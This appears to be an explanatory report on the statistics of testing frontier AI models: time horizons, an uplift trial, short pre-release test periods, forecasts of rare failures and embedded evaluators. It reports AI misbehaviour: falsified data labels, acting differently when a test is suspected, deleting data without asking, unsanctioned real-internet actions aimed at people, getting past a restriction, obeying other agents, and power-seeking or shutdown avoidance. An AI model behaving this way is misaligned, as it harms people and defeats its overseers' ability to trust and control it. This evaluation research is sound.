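Models would also improve while people worked on the tasks. In January, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to about 36 hours in the 15 weeks that ten people would need to do the forty-hour tasks. Even if METR could create the tasks instantly, the longest horizon it could measure would then be only slightly above those of the newest models.

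### Estimating human times

METR has since extended its test with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

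The update also includes open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks show weaknesses that automatically scored tasks could miss, but METR needs people to judge the work or supply a standard for it.

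Estimated times are much cheaper than timed attempts, but they can be unreliable. The HCAST contributor's task never had a successful baseline, so METR estimated its length mainly from the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

When the contributor removed all the tasks with estimated lengths from the 2025 data, the trend hardly changed. This may be because most of those tasks were too hard for any model at the time. If every model fails a task, recording its length as 10 hours or 18 makes little difference to the fitted curve. The result becomes less reassuring as models start passing such tasks, because the curve's 50% point then depends on their estimated lengths.

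Errors that vary with task length can also distort the trend. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using other people's estimates of how long its software repairs would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Horizons appeared to double every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. This is probably because the estimates for the easiest repairs were too low by the standard of METR's contractors, which made the horizons of weak models too short and later progress look too fast.

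Testers can also use work that people have already done. METR used the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR could then compare that cost with what AI agents spent on the same problem.

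The two methods agree, but neither involved timing anyone, and METR calls the result very uncertain. The contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that did not work, and a record of successful improvements leaves that time out. Still, a retrospective estimate can cover projects that took many people months, which METR could hardly pay a new group to repeat.

Testers can also learn how hard tasks are from the models' results. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted an item response model and a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI systems hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An item response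 model can rank tasks without human times, but testers still need some timed human attempts to express the ranking in hours.

### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Human baselines are expensive to collect, but they remain useful when a new model appears. Measuring how much a new model helps people requires a new test, because the participants have to use that model during the test. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of whether language models helped novices do biology laboratory work. The 153 participants worked with or without a model's help, and the main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of tasks.

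Random assignment partly replaces the pairing used in tests of robots. Two robot policies can be tested from the same towel position, but a novice who has done the work once is no longer a novice. Each participant can therefore give only one clean result, for one condition, and differences in skill between people remain as noise.

In the group with a model, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without one. Two more completions in the first group would have given it the higher rate.

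The trial had too few completions to show that the models made no difference. A 95% interval based on the Wilson method runs from a completion rate about 10 percentage points lower with a model to one 7 points higher. In relative terms, the results are compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a fifth of its value without them or nearly tripling it. If models had doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have detected the increase only about one time in four. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. The trial could reliably detect only a rise to about 22%.

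Only 4 of 77 people completed the sequence with a model's help, which would be almost impossible if most novices could do so. Testers can therefore rule out a very large effect, in which these models made the work easy for a typical participant in these conditions. They cannot rule out a smaller effect that might still matter if many people tried.

As with partial credit for robots, success on individual tasks gives more information than a pass or fail on the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues estimated that a model's help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a 26% reduction, no effect and a large improvement, so although 1.4 is the best single estimate, it is weak evidence that the models helped.

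If the width of that interval depended only on the number of participants, a trial four times as large would halve it on a logarithmic scale. With the same central estimate, 612 participants would give an interval from just above 1 to about 1.9, which would barely exclude no effect.

A per-task effect is also hard to convert into an effect on the whole sequence. If someone had to complete three tasks and the same multiplier applied independently to each, a 1.4-fold effect would become 2.7-fold, with an interval from 0.4 to 18. The observed completion rates do not support a large gain, but they are too uncertain to rule one out.

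### Results that arrive after the next model

The trial used models from mid-2025, which newer ones had superseded by the time the results appeared. METR's measurements give an idea of the change, although they cover software, not biology. o3, a leading model in the first half of 2025, had a horizon of about two hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the trial's results, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

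If the older models had clearly helped novices, developers would have good reason, despite the delay, to expect at least as much help from newer ones, unless new safeguards prevented it. Finding no clear benefit from the older models is much less reassuring about newer ones. To show before release that a new model gives little help, a developer would need new participants and would have to hold the model back until they finished.

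Reusing the earlier group that worked without a model would save time by halving the number of new participants, but the comparison would no longer be fully randomised. The new participants might have more laboratory experience or better instructors, and either could cause a difference between the groups. A small new group without a model would help to reveal such changes, but with a completion rate near 6%, 20 people would be expected to produce only about one completion.

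People's growing use of AI can also undermine a trial while it is running. In 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on tasks done by experienced software developers. Rein says the tools slowed the developers down by about 20% on average. In a follow-up, METR found signs that newer tools made developers faster, but some developers refused to take part or left out tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work. The remaining tasks were likely the ones where AI helped least, so the measured benefit was probably too small. Many developers had also begun running several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. METR now considers this design unreliable and is looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

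## The most capable language models before release: days, testers and rare behaviour

Tests that finish before a model's release avoid the biology trial's delay, but outside testers often have only a few days.

### Days, people and trials

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the test periods that developers and testers have published for models up to GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The table gives some of these test periods and adds a figure for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and safety tests.

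| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One-week window |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |
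| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research, which tests for deception and sabotage | 3 days |

All of these tests were shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers appropriate for most systemic risks. Many other models had outside testing, but nobody published how long it lasted. None of miclchen's entries gives the hours that testers worked, so the number of days is a poor measure of effort. A three-day test could mean 48 hours of work by two people or 480 hours by twenty.

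Some outside testers do not reach a conclusion in the time available, and others get no access. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Opus 5 reports that AISI tested that model on simulated computer networks. Anthropic names METR as an outside tester for the release that included Mythos 5.1.

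Three days is long enough to run many automated trials. Apollo ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels 17 times. In another 20,000 runs, the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. If Apollo had run the first version only 100 times, as it did with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

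Reading the records takes much longer than producing them. At 20 minutes each, a typical time for checking a customer-service conversation, one person would need 10,000 hours to check all 30,000 runs. Apollo had little time for its tests, and Astra's written reasoning often mentioned being in a test, in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. For these reasons, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

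The AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to a pilot review inside OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, according to CNA. If both worked eight hours every weekday, together they spent about 256 hours there.

### Thousands of trials, millions of uses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed language models answer billions a day. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model at that limit would fail about 300 times in a million uses.

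In a larger test of its own, OpenAI had Astra do the last part of 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' past use. An automatic monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. That is about 630 per million tasks, with a 95% interval of 450 to 880. The monitor flagged no task at the highest level of severity, but the true rate at that level could still be as high as 55 per million.

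The test is much stronger evidence that Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which received 73 serious flags on the same tasks, 39 more than Astra. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if a single failure would be catastrophic, halving the rate may not be enough.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict failures that do not appear in a small test. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that produced a safe answer may later produce a harmful one. The researchers measure each prompt's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may both pass a test when p is one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second, but the first is a much greater risk in deployment.

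The method turns each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher p gives a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

This is a straight line on a graph. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line. To forecast how likely the most failure-prone of 100,000 prompts is to fail, they take the line's score at a share of 1 in 100,000 and convert it back into a probability.

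The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same fraction. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest p, which represents the top 1 in 100, is 1 in 10⁶, and the highest, which represents the top 1 in 1,000, is 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast reduces it by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

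| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast p of the most failure-prone prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who asked for one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no failure. But according to the forecast, a million prompts would include one that makes the model fail about once in 15 attempts.

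The researchers use the same line to forecast the share of prompts whose p exceeds some threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once. If 10,000 prompts each have a p of 1 in 10,000, this chance is 63%.

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a prompt, measuring that chance by collecting answers would take millions of them. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one specific harmful answer and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. This takes a single calculation per prompt, but it leaves out every other wording of the same harmful information.

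### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers tested 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and used the results to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the test scores, including those of prompts that carry almost no risk.

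| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the ten highest | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

An error of a factor of 50 is the difference between 1 in 60 and 1 in 3,000. The average includes some very poor forecasts, since 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. The method also erred on the side of caution more often than the bell curve did. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

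The forecasts were more accurate when the researchers collected actual answers and checked them for a keyword, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. Forecasts of the highest p were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and three out of four correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%. But this version required at least a million answers, 100 for each of 10,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues also tested how a model behaves without an attacker, such as whether it chooses to gain power or avoid being shut down. They asked the model multiple-choice questions while varying the standing instructions a business might give it. When no instruction in the test had raised the probability of the unwanted choice above 50%, their forecast of its highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell-curve forecast. A model's answers to such questions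 may differ from what it does when it can act.

The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the highest p in the worked example were 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 1 in 60 to 1 in 15; if it were 1 in 30,000, the forecast would fall to about 1 in 310. Fitting ten points instead of two only reduces this sensitivity, and a small test may contain no prompt from the most dangerous part of the range.

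A tester can also use the forecasts to decide how to spend a budget. The researchers imagined a tester who wanted to find the prompt with the highest p and could buy either many prompts from a cheap model or a few from an expensive one. Choosing by the forecasts gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, choosing by the forecasts was right 79% of the time.

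The experiments extended the line to at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend it to a million times the size. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking this would require a billion prompts. The method would also be expensive to use on agents. At $20 a run, measuring 1,000 test cases 100 times each would cost $2 million.

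### When use differs from the test

The calculation assumes that deployment prompts come from the same mix as test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two mixes differ, and they note that attackers adapt their prompts to the model.

A small difference in the wording of instructions can change a failure rate by more than the forecasting error. AISI tested Astra on difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to be available. Astra acted outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled this out, a 30-fold difference. If a developer tested only with the clear instructions and customers wrote vague ones, the forecast would be based on the wrong rate.

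Developers can make tests more realistic by taking prompts from earlier use or from a small trial release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses before the model's release. Partners chosen by the developer can help find ordinary mistakes, but few are likely to want to misuse the model.

OpenAI's coding simulation used real tasks, with another model simulating the responses of the computer tools. When a judge model saw the original record next to Astra's simulated one, it mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time; guessing at random would give 50%. Even so, Astra mentioned a possible test in its reasoning in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a forecast based on the simulation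 will make its behaviour after release look better than it is. OpenAI also warns that its employees' tasks differ from the public's, so the flag rate does not directly measure risk after release.

Forecasting can continue after release, using real prompts instead of guesses about what users will ask. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest p seen so far and updating the line as use grows. A developer could then restrict the model if the forecast for the next month looked too risky. The method would still miss a change in how people use the model until the new prompts appeared in the data.

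### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure models' hacking abilities. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned actions on the real internet, some aimed at real people. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It found the behaviour because security staff noticed unusual network traffic, and it reports no evidence of resulting harm.

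Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14%. If the true rate were 8%, a test of ten runs would have a 43% chance of never showing the behaviour.

The combined rate also hides large differences between models. AISI tested seven, and the table separates the two that misbehaved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
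| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

The 8% rate pools runs from six models, a mixture nobody would deploy. If AISI had done more runs on the older models and fewer on Mythos 5, the rate would have been lower without any model behaving differently. The five other models had about nine runs each, and nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 30%.

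These intervals assume that the runs were independent, but they were not. AISI found that most of the behaviour came from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. That agent left accounts and other material online, which later agents found and used, so misbehaviour in one run made it more likely in later runs. If the 122 runs gave only as much information as about 30 independent ones, the interval for the combined rate would widen to between 3% and 23%.

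These rates should not be applied to public use, because customers do not get the models with these safeguards off. Some of the tasks also wrongly appeared to have no permitted solution, which may have pushed the agents towards forbidden ones. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The 122 runs show that the behaviour is possible, although one run would have been enough to show this.

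### Long runs and many agents

Some failures appear only after an agent has worked for a long time. OpenAI explains in a July 2026 account of models that work for hours, days or weeks that checking each action separately no longer reveals the intent of the whole run. Each step may look acceptable even when the steps together lead to something the user never allowed. In one incident, a model got past a restriction after an hour of trying, where earlier models had given up. A tester who stopped every run after half an hour would have missed this violation, however many runs there were.

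Suppose a behaviour never occurs in the first five hours of work but occurs in 1% of ten-hour runs. A test of 10,000 one-hour runs would find nothing, and the 3/n rule would seem to put the rate below 0.03%. A test of 300 ten-hour runs would have a 95% chance of finding the behaviour with less than a third of the machine time. The long runs could still cost more if the agent rereads its whole record at every step, because they would then use about three times as many tokens in total. The length of the test period is a stricter limit than money, because a week-long run cannot finish in three days on any budget.

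OpenAI's coding simulation partly avoids this problem by starting each trial from the stored record of an earlier conversation, so the trial can begin at a late stage. But other models made the earlier decisions in those records, so the simulation cannot show where Astra's own decisions would have led after several hours.

Longer conversations raise a similar issue for chatbots. According to Business Standard, a research paper that Anthropic published on November 13, 2026 recommends testing whole conversations instead of single prompts. One model plays the user and reacts to each answer, and the tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. If each reply had an independent 0.5% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with 20 replies would fail 9.5% of the time. The replies are not really independent, because a user can gradually change the context until the model gives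 an answer it refused at first, which a single-prompt test cannot detect.

A thousand of these conversations take as many replies as 20,000 single prompts, and a person or an automatic rater has to judge them all. Developers have good reason to do this extra work for products that people use in long conversations, but 20 replies is still a short test for agents that work for days.

Testing agents one at a time also misses what they do together. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs that could exchange information, and a test of a hundred isolated agents covers none of those pairs. In AISI's incident, later agents could use what an earlier agent had left behind only because they shared the same internet. OpenAI has begun to test how an agent responds to messages that appear to come from other agents. Astra engaged with these messages in 27% of samples and never followed their improper instructions,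 while GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in 84% and followed the improper instructions in 52%. These tests use prepared messages and do not measure how several agents working for the same user communicate.

### Waiting longer before release

One response to short tests is a minimum waiting period, which a November 2026 proposal would set at 10 days and might later raise to 90. The table shows how much evidence people could gather by reading records in that time. It assumes five reviewers working eight-hour days, 20 minutes per record, and waiting periods counted in calendar days.

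| Period | Working days | Records read | Bound on the failure rate if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's test of Astra | 3 | 360 | 1 in 120 |
| 10 days | 7 | 840 | 1 in 280 |
| EU code of practice | 20 | 2,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 90 days | 64 | 7,680 | 1 in 2,560 |

A 90-day wait gives a much better bound on the failure rate than a three-day test, but the bound is still far above one in a million. To reach one in a million, the five reviewers would have to read 3 million records without finding a failure, which would take them about 100 years. Automatic raters can read far more, but someone has to measure their mistakes.

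The extra weeks would help more with work that has to be done in order. Testers could run week-long tasks, investigate an odd result and design a new experiment to explain it. Apollo didn't have time for this kind of work on Claude Opus 4.6. A waiting period doesn't guarantee that time unless testers get the model on the first day and have enough people to use it. A 90-day wait would not help outside testers who got access only in the last three days.

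Delaying release also deprives people of whatever benefits the new system would bring, as with self-driving cars. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a public release unless the company also delays development and its own use of the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that a model can cause harm through internal use, and that someone could steal it before any customer has access. METR therefore favours earlier tests, better forecasts before training and stronger security throughout development.

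Putting the wait before internal use would partly answer this objection. After a July 2026 incident involving its agents, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. More testing also carries risk, since AISI's agents targeted real people during a test. Longer tests of capable agents need closer monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, both of which AISI has promised.

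### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, so they don't have to fit all their work into the days before a release. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, 2026. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. At eight hours per working day, Apollo's team would spend about 4,000 hours in total, roughly 16 times as many as the two researchers spent in the summer pilot.

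Evaluators can also study past trials. METR will examine records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including monitoring records and saved versions of the model. As with the simulated humanoid's falls, training records may contain failures too rare to find in a short test of the final model. Searching them takes experts' time but few new trials.

Critics consider the access too narrow. thezvi points out that evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, may talk only to certain staff and will not check whether the company follows its safety commitments. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and will list the questions it could not assess.

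Wider access would not be enough by itself, a point Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. If six people search training records for four months and report no sabotage, a reader needs to know how many records they examined, how they chose them and how often they would notice sabotage if it were there. Someone could measure that detection rate by hiding known examples of sabotage among the records. If the reviewers found only half of them, their report of no sabotage would be much less reassuring.

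### What more money would buy

More funding would pay for more trials almost immediately. GPT-6 Astra averaged $397 per task on the long terminal benchmark described earlier, so 10,000 such runs would cost about $4 million. A tester with a few thousand dollars can run only short tasks or very few long ones.

Experienced evaluators are harder to add quickly. If twelve models a year each needed an assessment the size of Apollo's, the work would take 24 people full-time. The six people working at OpenAI cannot also test another company's model during those four months, and new staff need time to learn how to design these tests. Extra money will therefore probably increase the number of runs sooner than the number of people who can interpret them.

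Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science of outside evaluation and the independence of the field. An evaluator that relies on a developer for income has a reason to avoid displeasing it. Public funding removes that reason but does not guarantee access to models. AISI is a government body, and Anthropic could still release Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first.
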